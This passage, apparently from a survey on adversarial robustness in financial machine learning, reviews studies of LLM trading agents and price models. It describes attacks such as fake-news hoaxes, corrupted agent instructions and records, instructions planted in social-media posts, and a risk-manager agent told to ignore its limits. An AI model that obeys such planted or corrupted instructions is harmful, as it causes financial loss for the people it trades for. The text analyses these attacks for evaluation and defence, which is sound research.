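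Wang and Saxena gave three language models a share's recent prices and a position of 300 shares, and asked each for one order. Some of the 108 market situations included an invented, unsourced report that regulators were investigating the company's accounts. GPT-5.6 Luna sold in 77% of the situations with the report, and DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold in all of them. Each sale covered all or nearly all of the shares. DeepSeek and Luna behaved much the same when the report instead described a cut in the profit forecast or the chief executive's resignation.

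The researchers also replayed four hoaxes that had moved real markets. In 2000, a false press release erased $2.2 billion of Emulex's market value in 16 minutes. All three models sold everything each time they were shown it. They differed on the 2013 tweet from a hacked Associated Press account and a false 2023 report of an explosion at the Pentagon. DeepSeek and Gemini sold in at least 90% of cases, while Luna held in 318 of 324, usually explaining that the item needed confirmation.

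In the replay of the 2013 tweet, Gemini sold in only 28% of cases when the tweet named Barack Obama, and most of its other answers mentioned the hack or called the item a hoax. When the researchers replaced the name with "the President", Gemini sold in 96% of cases. It had probably remembered the event rather than judged the report. Evaluators need newly written hoaxes to avoid this problem, just as they need price data from outside the training period.

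Selling on an unconfirmed report is sometimes reasonable, and many human investors sold Emulex. Suppose the price falls a further 8% if a report is true, while selling on a false report costs 2% because the price recovers. Selling then pays on average if more than one in five such reports is true. An agent that ignores all news would get a perfect score on an evaluation that contains only false reports, so the evaluation should also include true reports and measure whether the agent responds differently to them.

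### Tampering with an agent's instructions and records

An agent reads more than news, and an intruder could corrupt any of it. Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *TradeTrap*, ran two types of agent on about 100 large US technology and other shares for one October, starting with $5,000 and without trading fees. One agent chose its own steps and tools. The other followed a fixed sequence of analysis, decision and order. The researchers corrupted one component at a time:

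| Corrupted component | Return of agent that chooses its steps | Return of agent with fixed steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8% | about 1% |
| Instructions | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Stored history of trades | 1.9% | −0.2% |
| Reported current holdings | 9.8% | −61.0% |

In the last row, the researchers told the first agent after every purchase that it still owned none of a certain stock. It kept buying, and its average largest holding rose from 26% to 44% of the portfolio. Prices happened to rise that month, so the tampering increased its return. An evaluator who looked only at returns would have recorded an improvement, although the agent had lost control of its risk.

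The agent with fixed steps received the opposite false information, that it always owned some of the stock. It kept selling shares it did not have, which is a bet that the price will fall, and lost 61% of its money as the market rose. The fixed steps did not protect it because none of them checked the reported holdings against the broker's records.

That agent had seemed less sensitive to corrupted instructions, but it had invested only about a fifth of its money to begin with. Its return fell from 0.91% to 0.57%, a drop of more than a third. Yan and colleagues also report that it withstood fake news, earning 5.8%, which they call close to its normal result. Their other runs of the same agent without interference do not support that claim, as they earned only 0.9% to 1.0%.

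The fake news did harm the agent that chooses its own steps. Genuine news raised its return from 7.8% to 11.6%, but adding fabricated stories to the feed reduced it to 5.3%, less than the agent earned with no news.

Unlike publishing a false story, changing an agent's stored history or reported holdings requires access to the firm's system. In another test, the researchers fed an agent false prices in which Microsoft fell by 61% in a day, about 3,000 times the change that Nehemya and colleagues allowed. The agent bought heavily, sold everything on the false recovery, and then wrongly counted shares it had sold among its holdings. This error is a useful finding about reliability, but a simple filter on price jumps would have blocked the attack.

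### Teams of agents

Some developers divide the work among several agents that exchange messages. *Adversarial Robustness in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Trading Systems*, a study presented at a workshop of the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, tested a system with agents acting as analysts, researchers, a trader and a risk manager. It used a different attack for each role, tested them on six technology shares, and found weaknesses in every role. Corrupted instructions or data in one agent could affect the final trade.

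Na, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, tested the same four roles and measured how often the attacks worked. Their system made 305 daily decisions on Bitcoin and four technology shares in early 2026. They counted an attack as successful if it changed a decision to the one the attacker wanted, and left out days when the system would have made that decision anyway:

| Agent attacked | Success in forcing "sell" | Success in forcing "buy" |
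|---|---|---|
| News analyst, with a tenth of articles fabricated | 21.8% | 19.1% |
| Social-media analyst, with instructions planted in a tenth of posts | 29.8% | 24.0% |
| Researcher, told to argue for the attacker's choice | 41.9% | 53.3% |
| Trader, told to reverse its decisions | 18.0% | 13.8% |
| Risk manager, told to ignore its limits | 95.5% | 98.9% |

The risk manager made the final decision, so corrupting it bypassed the other agents' work. The table does not rank the roles by vulnerability, because the attacks require different levels of access. An outsider can plant articles and posts, but changing an agent's instructions requires access to the system.

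Changed decisions were also a poor guide to lost money. With a simulated $100,000, an attack on the risk manager lowered the final value by $43 on average, but the typical successful attack did not lower it at all. The simulation did not allow bets on falling prices, so an order to sell had no effect when the account owned no shares. Planted instructions in social-media posts succeeded much less often but cost $30 on average.

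A natural defence is to have three analyst agents vote instead of having one agent combine their reports. When one news analyst read fabricated articles meant to force a sale, voting reduced the attack's success rate from 5.6% to 0.7%. When the articles favoured buying, voting raised it from 23.6% to 44.2%. On 44.6% of the days in question, at least one uncorrupted analyst already favoured buying, so the corrupted vote was enough for a majority. Evaluators who tested only forced sales would have recommended the wrong design. These results are for GPT-4.1, and the pattern was less consistent with Qwen3.

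The voting system also performed best without interference, beating buying and holding the same assets by 12.3 percentage points. With the fabricated articles, this lead shrank to 0.3 points. The lead of the system with one deciding agent fell from 5.4 points to 1.4.

The layout of the agents also mattered in another experiment. *Contagion on the Trading Floor* (Sua, Dong and colleagues, 2026) added posts about Apple to the social-media feed of a trading system over one month in 2021. Posts with randomly chosen positive or negative views raised its return by 0.9 to 2.3 points. Posts that were always negative lowered it by 0.6 points when they made up 15% of what the analyst read, and by 4.4 points at 75%. A single agent that read everything lost 5.2 to 6.2 points, while a team in which one agent argued for buying and another for selling lost at most 1.3.

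The difference between random and one-sided posts resembles that between random and chosen orders in an order book, but the researchers fixed only the posts' direction and did not search for the worst ones. An adversary who knew how the team resolved disagreements might do more damage. GPT-4o mini was also trained on text written after the month tested, so it may have known how Apple's shares had performed. Na and colleagues avoided this problem by testing only on data from after their models' training.

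### When inactivity looks like robustness

A model that always gives the same answer looks perfectly robust, however useless the answer is, because no perturbation can change it. In tests of agents, that answer is usually to do nothing.

*TraderBench* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on six cryptocurrency trading tasks, counting one model's longer-reasoning version separately. Each model traded on recorded prices at four levels of manipulation. The lowest level left the prices unaltered. The second added 2% random noise and bursts of trading volume. The third mixed noise with false trends and false breakouts, in which the price seems to leave its usual range. The highest planted false signals aimed at common trading rules. The score, from 0 to 100, combines total return, Sharpe ratio, the share of winning trades and maximum drawdown.

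| Model | Unaltered | Noise | Mixed | False signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 32.9 | 33.8 | 33.5 | 32.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.3 | 32.6 | 33.2 | 33.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 47.2 | 46.7 | 47.0 | 49.2 |
| GPT-4o | 43.1 | 42.7 | 50.1 | 49.1 |
| Gemma3-27B | 62.7 | 34.2 | 53.6 | 55.2 |

Grok, Qwen3-8B and six other models scored about 33 at every level. Judged only by the drop in score from unaltered prices, they would rank as the most robust of the group. Yuan and colleagues conclude that these models followed a fixed strategy, probably trading very little or buying once and holding, and call the result "robustness through inaction". They inferred this from the flat scores and did not report how many trades each model made, which would have confirmed or ruled out the explanation.

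Gemma lost 28 points under noise, more than any other model, and the researchers describe it as the most exploitable. But its lowest score at any noise level, 34.2, was slightly higher than the lowest score of each of the eight flat models, and it scored far higher than they did on unaltered prices. The lowest score is closer than the drop to the definition of worst-case error, and GPT-5.2 did best by this measure. Comparing models by their drop can therefore lead to the opposite choice from comparing them by their lowest score.

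These scores come from a single run per model, so small differences mean little. The alterations were also fixed in advance rather than searched for. Gemma lost much less under the false signals than under plain noise, which suggests that the highest level was far from the worst case, at least for that model.

Evaluators should report an agent's performance on unaltered data, its performance under attack, and the number and size of its trades together. Agents may perform poorly even without an attack. *AI-Trader* (2025), which tested agents in live US, Chinese and cryptocurrency markets, found that most earned poor returns and managed risk badly. If an agent loses money without interference, an attack that stops it trading may even improve its returns.

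Trading activity also has to be measured separately for each type of input. In Wang and Saxena's experiment, Luna never traded on price changes alone, even after a fall of 6% in five minutes. A test that altered only prices would have shown no instability, even though a single invented headline made Luna sell its whole position in most cases.

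## From a wrong prediction to lost money and moving prices

An error rate measures how often forecasts are wrong, but a trading firm loses money only when a wrong forecast leads to an order. The loss depends on the size of the order and when the system exits the trade. If the order moves the price and other traders react, the damage can spread well beyond the firm.

### What one wrong forecast costs

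Recall the invented order book, which offers 1,000 shares for sale at $10.01 to $10.03 and has buyers for 1,000 shares at $9.97 to $9.99. A model wrongly forecasts a rise. Before fees, the cost could be any of these:

| What the trading system does | Pays | Receives | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the forecast because the model's probability is too low | – | – | $0 |
| Buys 300 shares and sells them back at once | $3,004 | $2,997 | $7 |
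| Buys 1,000 shares and sells them back at once | $10,022 | $9,981 | $41 |
| Buys 1,000 shares and sells them an hour later at $9.50 | $10,022 | $9,500 | $522 |

The larger order loses 4.1 cents per share instead of 2.3 because it uses up the best prices and the rest fills at worse ones. The last row also includes the effect of bad timing.

Suppose three firms use models with the same 5% error rate, each wrong in 50 of 1,000 forecasts. The first firm's system ignores all 50 wrong forecasts and loses nothing. The second buys 300 shares on each one, the order book refills each time, and the firm loses $350 in total. The third ignores 49 of them but holds 1,000 shares after the other one and loses $522.

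An adversary would aim for the fourth row. To find it, an evaluator can put money into the formula for worst-case error, replacing the loss L with the trading loss C in dollars:

worst-case trading loss = E[ max over δ in S of C(x + δ) ]

C covers every step from the altered input x + δ to the closed position, including the rules that set the order size. The perturbation that maximizes C may differ from the one that causes the most wrong forecasts. A search for wrong forecasts might use its budget on moments when the system would not have traded anyway.

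### Tests that measure money

Gallagher and colleagues tested their attacks on a simulated trading account. Their network took 30 daily price changes of Google shares as input and chose "buy" or "sell" based on the expected price two weeks later. They trained it on data from 2006 to 2014 and simulated trading on the years after that. As they raised the perturbation in ten equal steps up to $4.54, the average daily price change, the simulated profit fell. Altering only one of the 30 entries, by up to about $10, reduced the profit by roughly half as much.

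The researchers then corrupted the training data instead of the prices. They picked the 10% of training examples that had been least profitable in a simulation, swapped their "buy" and "sell" labels, and trained a new model. Its accuracy was only slightly lower, but a profit of $2,748 became a loss of $915. They suggest this is because profit gives more weight to very costly trades. A firm that retrains its model and checks only its accuracy could miss such a change.

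The amounts are less reliable than the direction. Retraining the unattacked model from a new random start changed its loss on the test data from 4.95 to 2.65, so comparing a single pair of models cannot separate the effect of the attack from random variation in training. Both losses are also poor. If they are averages per forecast, as is usual for this loss, a model that always gave a probability of 50% would have had a loss of 0.69. The model still made money, perhaps because Google's share price roughly doubled over the test years, so almost any buying strategy would have been profitable. Because the model used daily data and a two-week horizon, a person could also have reviewed every trade.

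Faghan, Piazza and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Algorithmic Trading Policies*, attacked agents that had learned to trade by reinforcement learning, which means trying actions and favouring those that earned a higher reward. One agent traded bitcoin on hourly prices, starting with $10,000 and ten bitcoins, or very roughly $100,000 in all. Its reward was based on the Sharpe ratio. The researchers knew the agent's parameters and altered the latest record it read. In some attacks, any other action counted as a success, and in others they chose the action they wanted. The paper gives the results as charts, so these figures are approximate:

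| Search and goal | Largest shortfall in reward | Largest shortfall in net worth |
|---|---|---|
| Single step, any other action | 3 million | $250 |
| Slower search, any other action | 140 million | less than $50 |
| Single step, chosen action | 20 million | $2,000 |
| Slower search, chosen action | 140 million | $1,400 |

The second attack reduced the agent's reward as much as any other but cost it hardly any money, and for part of the run the account was worth more than it would have been without the attack. The third attack reduced reward by only about a seventh as much but cost the most money, about 2% of the account in at most 250 hours. Faghan and colleagues conclude that total reward does not necessarily reflect an attack's effect on net worth.

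The reward formula probably explains much of this. To avoid dividing by zero, the software adds a tiny number to the standard deviation in the Sharpe ratio. When the account's value barely changes, the standard deviation is close to zero and the ratio becomes enormous. A small change in trading can then lower the reward by millions of points while the account loses almost no money. Developers often judge a learning agent by the reward it was trained on, so an evaluator has to calculate the account's value separately.

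The number of changed decisions was also a poor guide to the money lost. In the first row, the search changed the type of action (buy, sell or wait) in only 6 of 242 attempts, yet the account fell about $250 behind.

Lost money is a noisy measure of an attack's effect because one changed trade affects every later one. Apruzzese and Rizvani also point out that a changed trade may raise the profit by chance. An evaluator can therefore report both the loss on the trade that the perturbation caused, measured until the position closes, and the change in profit over the whole run. The loss on the trade is easier to attribute to the attack, but the change over the whole run includes the later effects and must be averaged over many runs to be meaningful.

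### Credit models in calm and nervous markets

Breuer and colleagues' stress scenarios showed that a bank's worst case depends on the state of the economy, and the effect of an attack on a model might too. Baviskar (2025), in *Conditional Adversarial Fragility in Financial Machine Learning under Macroeconomic Stress*, tested this on consumer loans that the US company Lending Club made in 2014 and 2015. The calm group contained loans made when the VIX, an index of the volatility that investors expect in US shares, was below 15, and the stress group contained loans made when it was above 20. Baviskar trained a separate model on each group to predict defaults, then attacked both models with the same ten-step gradient search.

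The headline measure is the AUROC, which is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk score than a randomly chosen good borrower. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. The attack lowered it by 0.045 in the calm group and by 0.088 in the stress group, and the study concludes that stress nearly doubled the model's fragility. Its other measures give a different picture:

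| Effect of the attack | Calm | Stress |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in AUROC | 0.045 | 0.088 |
| Fall in accuracy | 40.5 points | 38.2 points |
| Rise in expected loss per loan | $334 | $320 |
| Rise in missed defaults, flagging the riskiest half | 1.4 points | 4.1 points |
| Rise in missed defaults, flagging the riskiest tenth | 4.3 points | 4.1 points |

Accuracy and expected loss got slightly worse in the calm group. The claim that fragility doubled is based on the AUROC and on one of the three cut-offs for flagging loans.

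The baseline is a more serious problem. Before the attack, both models had an AUROC of 1.0000, so they ranked essentially every defaulter above every good borrower. Nobody can predict consumer defaults that well. The most likely cause is that the models saw information recorded after the loan was made. The public Lending Club files do contain such fields, including the amounts borrowers have repaid. If so, the results reveal little about models that have to forecast defaults without that information. The study instead attributes the score to the "high separability" of the data and treats it as a clean starting point. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (Baviskar, 2025), a companion study, used other credit data, and its model had an AUROC of 0.735 before any attack. An attack with half the stress study's budget raised that model's expected loss by about 5%, compared with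 198% to 213% in the stress study.

Expected loss is also an imperfect measure of lost money. The formula multiplies the predicted probability of default by the amount the lender would lose, and the attack changes the prediction but not which borrowers default. The fall in accuracy suggests that at least a fifth of all the loans were good ones that the attacked models flagged as bad. A lender that trusted those scores would mainly lose business by refusing sound customers, and the formula does not measure that cost.

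The two groups also had different models, which may explain some of the difference. The United States had no recession in either year, so the stress group tests nervous markets rather than a crisis. The idea is still worth testing, because Nehemya and colleagues' price patterns also behaved differently in the week of February 2018 when markets fell sharply, although they worked less well then.

### When other traders react

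The losses so far fall on one firm, but an order based on a wrong forecast also gives the rest of the market new information. Buying 1,000 shares in the invented order book removes every visible offer. If the next seller asks $10.06, the mid-price rises from $10.00 to $10.025, and the exchange sends the new book to everyone. Some trading systems will buy because they predict that the price will keep rising, while others will sell because the share now looks expensive.

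The balance between these reactions determines how far the price goes. Suppose the first order moves the price by m, and every cent of movement leads other traders to place orders that move it another g cents. The movements add up to

m + gm + g²m + … = m / (1 − g)

for g below 1. With m at 2.5 cents, the total is 5 cents if g is 0.5 and 25 cents if g is 0.9. At 1 or above, the price runs away until someone stops trading or the exchange intervenes. If most traders push the price back, g is negative and the movement shrinks. Real reactions vary from second to second, but the formula shows why the same wrong order can disappear in one market and set off a slide in another.

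The best-known example in the United States is the flash crash of 6 May 2010. The staffs of two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructed it in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). At 2:32 p.m., a large fund began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

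High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts and quickly sold them on, largely to one another. In 14 seconds, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, nearly half of all trading, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The rising volume made the program sell faster. It finished in about 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of that size had taken the same fund more than five hours.

In a simplified model of the loop, every contract the program sells changes hands h more times, so its selling adds 9% × (1 + h) of one minute's volume to the next minute's. If h is 5, the added share is 54% and volume settles at about 2.2 times its normal level. If h is 10, the share is 99% and volume would approach 100 times its normal level.

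Share indices fell a further 5% to 6% within minutes. Many automated traders paused, and some shares briefly traded for a cent. The exchange then halted trading in the futures for five seconds, and the price began to recover.

Knight Capital's accident was simpler. According to the SEC's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician failed to install new software on one of the eight servers that sent the broker's orders to exchanges. On 1 August 2012, instructions meant for the new software activated an old function on that server, which kept sending orders because it no longer tracked whether customers' orders had been filled. While handling 212 customer orders, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. In 75 of the 154 stocks affected, its trades made up more than a fifth of the volume and contributed to price moves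 of more than 5%.

No adversarial input to a learned model caused either event. The fund's program followed a fixed rule, and Knight's orders came from a faulty installation, not a forecast. Manipulation did take place on the day of the flash crash. A London trader, Navinder Sarao, later pleaded guilty to spoofing in the same futures contract. How much his orders contributed to the crash is disputed, and the regulators' 2010 report does not mention him.

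In 2010, programs reacted to one another within seconds, and a five-second halt was enough to interrupt them. At Knight, the loss grew for as long as the orders continued, and staff were slow to find the cause. Automatic emails had mentioned the fault 97 times before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. During the accident, staff removed the new software from the seven working servers, which made them fail too. If a wrong prediction keeps triggering orders, the size of each mistake may matter less than the time it takes someone to notice and stop the orders.

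### Why a backtest cannot show a market move

Recorded prices in a backtest do not respond to simulated orders, so both m and g are zero in the formula above.

The order-book simulation of Goldblum and colleagues goes a step further by letting the adversary's orders change the model's input, but every other order stays as it was in 2019. The simulation can therefore show that the model would have forecast "down", but not whether the resulting sale would have lowered the price.

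A backtest can therefore understate the harm from an attack, but it can also overstate it. Gallagher and colleagues acknowledge that if someone moved a share price by trading, other investors might move it back. A backtest is more reliable for attacks that corrupt a data feed, as long as the victim's orders are small.

In a closed-loop simulation, trading programs send orders to a simulated exchange, which matches them and publishes the updated order book to all the programs, which then respond. One example is BSE, an open-source exchange first released in 2012. It lets traders place and cancel several kinds of order and includes a number of well-known trading algorithms. *Automated Creation of a High-Performing Algorithmic Trader via Deep Learning* (2020) describes a neural network that learned from BSE's order-book snapshots and then outperformed existing algorithms in the same simulated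 market. An evaluator could replace that network with a price-forecasting model and let an adversary place orders against it.

To measure price distortion, the evaluator would run the market twice from the same random starting point, once with the adversary and once without. The difference between the two price paths is the effect of the attack in that pair of runs. One extra order can change every later trade, so a single pair is not enough to estimate the typical effect. If the price difference varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 5 cents, the average over 100 pairs has a standard error of half a cent. The evaluator can use the same runs to measure the victim's loss, the adversary's profit or cost, and the time the price takes to recover.

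The result depends on who else is in the simulated market. If most of the programs follow trends, they will amplify any push to the price, and if most are bargain hunters, they will absorb it. The evaluator therefore has to check that the simulated market resembles the real one before the attack, for example in its spread and volatility, and then repeat the test with several mixtures of traders. The programs also need different reaction times, because a simulation in which they all react at the same instant cannot reproduce a loop like the one in 2010, in which some traders were much faster than others.

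### Markets made of learning agents

In *Robust Market Making via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Spooner and Savani (2020) trained a market maker against an adversary. A market maker offers to buy and sell the same asset at all times and earns the spread between the two prices. Its main risk is holding a large stock when the price falls. The researchers turned a standard mathematical model of this business into a game in which the adversary chooses, within limits, how the price drifts and how readily other traders accept the market maker's offers. The adversary gains whatever the market maker loses.

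Market makers trained against an adversary became cautious without any explicit penalty for risk. They also performed better on standard financial measures than conventionally trained ones, whether or not the adversary was present in the test. This is encouraging because robustness often reduces performance. But the adversary controls the conditions of a simplified market and does not place orders in an order book, so the experiment shows how a market maker can prepare for hostile conditions, not how it would respond to misleading data.

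*Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), by economists at the European Central Bank (ECB) and elsewhere, studies a market of artificial investors with no adversary. Each investor holds shares in a fund and decides whether to cash them in early or stay. When many cash in, the fund has to sell assets at low prices, which leaves less for those who stay. Theory predicts that everybody cashes in if the fund's prospects are weak and everybody stays if the prospects are strong. When the prospects are in between, either outcome can sustain itself, because each investor wants to do what the others do.

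Some of the investors used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that keeps a running estimate of the value of each action. When there was a risk that the fund's investment would default, these investors all cashed in, even where the prospects were strong and staying would have paid more. The researchers attribute this to the "hot stove effect", named after a cat that burns itself once on a hot stove and then avoids cold stoves too.

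The arithmetic is simple. Suppose cashing in always pays 1, while staying pays 2 nine times out of ten and nothing otherwise, or 1.8 on average. After each round, the investor updates its estimate:

estimate ← estimate + α · (payout − estimate)

With α at 0.5 and an estimate of 1.8, a single default lowers the estimate to 0.9. Staying now looks worse than cashing in, so the investor starts cashing in and rarely learns that its estimate is too low.

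The other investors were language models that received a description of the situation. They never cashed in when the fund's prospects were strong, and the default risk did not affect them. When prospects were in the middle range, identical models with identical instructions formed different beliefs about what the others would do, so their behaviour was hard to predict. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues report in *Ex Machina*, the longer paper behind the article, that the models agreed much more often when each received its own slightly inaccurate information about the fund's prospects. These private signals gave each model a reason to prefer one belief over another.

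The Q-learning result matters for worst-case evaluation because it shows that a group of agents can fail together on accurate data. The experiment has no order book or second-by-second price changes, so it is evidence about runs on funds and only indirect evidence about fast trading. It also compares simple Q-learning with language models, while trading firms may use more elaborate learning methods that explore enough to correct the hot stove effect.

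Central banks are now building simulations closer to a trading market. *Project Logos* (2026), from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), places agents based on language models in a simulated financial market as portfolio managers, so that central banks can observe them. The BIS announced the project in June with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank, and lists it as ongoing. Later that month, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in *Agents of change* that the three institutions were experimenting with ways to find out which aspects of an agent's design could lead to herding, where many agents make the same trades at once. The work may also test remedies, such as writing public policy goals into the agents' objectives.

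In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, a letter to Parliament in April, the Bank's Breeden (2026) wrote that financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that would threaten the whole system, but that the risk could grow rapidly. In June, she said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research.

The warnings became more specific in November. Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, reports that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, thinks AI trading agents could collude, amplify price swings and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers. The committee's assessment that month examined what could happen when many agents respond to similar information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).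 Simulations that might test these judgements are still under way.

### Do similar models fail together?

The error rate of one model doesn't show how often many firms' models will be wrong at the same time. Suppose 20 firms each have a model that is wrong 5% of the time. The chance that at least ten of the models are wrong at the same moment is about one in 90 million if their errors are independent, but one in 20 if all the firms use the same model.

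Wrong predictions also lose more money when several firms act on them at the same time. In the invented order book, a firm that wrongly buys 300 shares and sells them back loses $7. If three firms do this one after another and the book refills in between, they lose $21 in total. If they all buy at once and then all sell at once, they trade 900 shares at worse prices and lose $35 in total.

The usual evidence that models share weaknesses is that patterns made to fool one model also fool others. Nehemya and colleagues' patterns transferred almost completely between networks, but those networks shared their training data and data preparation. Goldblum and colleagues found that transfer varied widely between pairs of models, and Su and colleagues' patterns lost much of their effect on other models.

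These studies show that models can share weaknesses, but the models they tested may be more alike than those of competing firms. Trading firms also have a reason to differ, because a signal that everyone follows soon stops being profitable. They may forecast over different periods and hold opposite positions. If one firm wrongly buys while another wrongly sells, their orders partly offset each other and the price hardly moves. A collective failure requires the models to be wrong in the same direction at about the same time, and the firms using them to trade enough to move the price.

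Such coincidences are more likely because models often receive the same data, even if the models themselves are very different. An exchange sends every order to all its subscribers at once, and a corrupted broker feed reaches all the broker's clients.

The 2026 evidence on whether agents make similar decisions is mixed. Wang and Saxena tested three models from different companies, and all three usually sold on the same invented report. On two of the historical hoaxes, however, one model almost always held while the other two usually sold. The models did not trade with each other, so the experiment measures how similar their decisions were, not the price fall those decisions might cause.

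The ECB study suggests that similarity between models is not the only source of danger. Copies of the same language model disagreed when they had the same information and agreed when their information differed slightly. The Q-learning investors each learned separately and still made the same costly choice. Anand and colleagues also cite theoretical work by Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), who argue that AI's speed and reliance on common data could make the change from a calm market to a crisis more abrupt. Counting how many firms buy a model from the same supplier would therefore be a crude measure of the risk.

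An evaluator with access to several firms' models, such as a regulator, could measure joint failure by applying one perturbation to all of them at the same moment and counting how often they make the same mistake. If two models are each pushed to a wrong "down" 5% of the time and their errors are independent, both would be wrong together 0.25% of the time. A measured rate of 4% would be 16 times as high. The evaluator could then feed both models' orders into a closed-loop simulation to see how far the price falls.

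## Repairing a model and testing it again

After a search finds perturbations that mislead a model, its developer can retrain the model to resist them or add a check on the data before it reaches the model. Either repair can reduce accuracy on ordinary data or delay orders. It can also seem more effective than it is if the evaluator tests it only on perturbations found before the repair.

### Adversarial training

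Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters, θ, to lower its average loss. Adversarial training lowers the worst-case error instead:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

The maximum is the evaluator's search, and the minimum is the training that responds to it. In practice, the developer alternates between the two:

1. Take a batch of recorded inputs and the outcomes that followed.
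2. For each input, search for the most damaging perturbation, using the model's current parameters.
3. Adjust the parameters to lower the loss on the altered inputs, keeping the original outcomes as the correct answers.
4. Repeat with the next batch.

If the price rose after a recorded minute, the model must learn to forecast "up" for the altered version of that minute too. With a ten-step search, each adjustment to the model takes about eleven gradient calculations instead of one, so training takes roughly eleven times as long. The finished model is no larger and forecasts just as fast, which makes this repair attractive for time-critical models.

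*TSFool* (2022) describes a version that takes less computation. It produces altered copies of the training data once, adds them to the originals and retrains the model. Because those perturbations are tailored to the old parameters, others that the model has not trained on may do more damage after retraining. A weak search in step 2 causes a similar problem, because the model learns to resist only the perturbations that search can find.

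### Why accuracy can fall

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) explains the loss of accuracy with a simple classification problem, which can be restated as a price forecast. In this version, with invented numbers, one strong signal is +1 or −1 and points the right way 95% of the time. There are also 10,000 weak signals, which average +0.03 before a rise and −0.03 before a fall, each with a standard deviation of 1. Each is nearly useless alone, but their sum averages 300 in the right direction with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. Ordinary training will therefore favour the weak signals.

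An adversary who can shift every signal by 0.06 turns each average of +0.03 into −0.03, which makes the sum wrong 99.9% of the time. The strong signal hardly changes. A model that uses only the strong signal is right 95% of the time with or without the adversary, but its accuracy on ordinary data is almost five points lower than the sum's. Tsipras and colleagues proved that this trade-off is unavoidable. With these numbers, any model that is right at least 99% of the time on ordinary data is right at most 19% of the time under attack, however much training data it has.

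Price models rely on many weak signals and seldom have a strong one, so the theory suggests they could lose much of their small advantage over guessing.

Adversarial training can instead improve ordinary performance when training data are scarce, because the altered copies act as extra examples. Tsipras and colleagues saw this on small sets of images. On financial data, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) found in *ASAT* that adversarial training with perturbations scaled differently at different time steps improved both ordinary performance and robustness.

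In Baviskar's companion study on credit scoring, adversarial training also slightly raised the AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks borrowers by risk, from 0.735 to 0.743 on unaltered data and from 0.658 to 0.666 under attack. The attack still lowered the AUROC by about 0.077, as much as before the training. But the predicted probabilities became more reliable under attack, as their average gap from the actual default rates fell from about 8 percentage points to 3.

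Among existing models, too, the more robust one isn't always much less accurate. In the 2025 tests of large forecasting models by Zhang and colleagues, TimesFM was far easier to mislead than UniTS. On unaltered data, UniTS was at least as accurate as TimesFM on four of the eight datasets, and its error was at most 17% higher on the others. The researchers attribute its robustness to training on several kinds of task. A developer can therefore sometimes gain a lot of robustness by choosing a different model, before repairing anything.

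### Two repairs of price models

The two best-known results for market data seem to contradict each other. Nehemya and colleagues retrained their model on data that included their own attack pattern, labelled with the correct outcomes, and concluded that this kind of retraining does not suit trading. *RobustFTS* (2026) combines adversarial training, random noise scaled to recent volatility, and a detector, and reports a large gain with little downside.

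| | Nehemya and colleagues | *RobustFTS* |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of the attack | Share of forecasts forced to "increase" | Share of predictions that stay robust |
| Before the repair | Over 90% | 12.4% |
| After the repair | About 70% | 73.2% |
| Cost on ordinary data | Directional accuracy fell from almost 70% to just under 60% | Root mean squared error rose by 2% |

The figures for Nehemya and colleagues are for retraining data in which 40% of the examples were altered. They are worse than they look, because the retrained model did only about as well as the original model would have with half of its forecasts replaced by coin tosses. That replacement would have cut the share of "increase" forecasts under attack from about 92% to 71%, and directional accuracy from about 67% to 58.5%.

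A likely reason is the size of the perturbation. Random changes of 0.02% of the price already reversed about one forecast in six, so the price movements these models learn from cannot be much larger than the changes they were supposed to ignore.

The accuracy lost in the repair could also cost the firm more than the attack would. In the earlier example, where each trade wins or loses 10 basis points and costs 2, the original model is right 67% of the time and earns 1.4 basis points per trade, while the repaired model is right 59% of the time and loses 0.2. If the attack lowers the original model's accuracy to 50%, that model loses 2 basis points on each attacked trade. Even if the attack did not reduce the repaired model's accuracy at all, the firm would do better with the original unless the attack hit more than about 47% of its trades.

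The contrast with *RobustFTS* is partly due to the different measures. In the balanced test data of Nehemya and colleagues, about half the forecasts are "increase" without an attack. Rates of 92% and 70% under attack therefore mean that the pattern changed about 42% and 20% of forecasts, so the share that survived rose from about 58% to 80%. If *RobustFTS* also counts surviving forecasts, its repaired models are slightly less robust than the one that Nehemya and colleagues rejected. Its starting point of 12.4% also suggests a much stronger attack, perhaps fitted to each input or with a larger budget. The budgets are hard to compare because the abstract of *RobustFTS* gives only "market-realistic bounds" as the limit on perturbations.

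The 2% rise in root mean squared error may not be small, because most of that error comes from price movements that nobody can predict. Even a very good model of short-term returns, like the one in *From orders to prices*, may explain only about 2% of their variation. A model that always forecast "no change" would have an error only 1% higher, and no perturbation could alter its forecasts. The 2% rise could therefore mean that the repair made the forecasts worthless, or it could mean very little if the original model was poor. Directional accuracy or profit after costs would show which is true.

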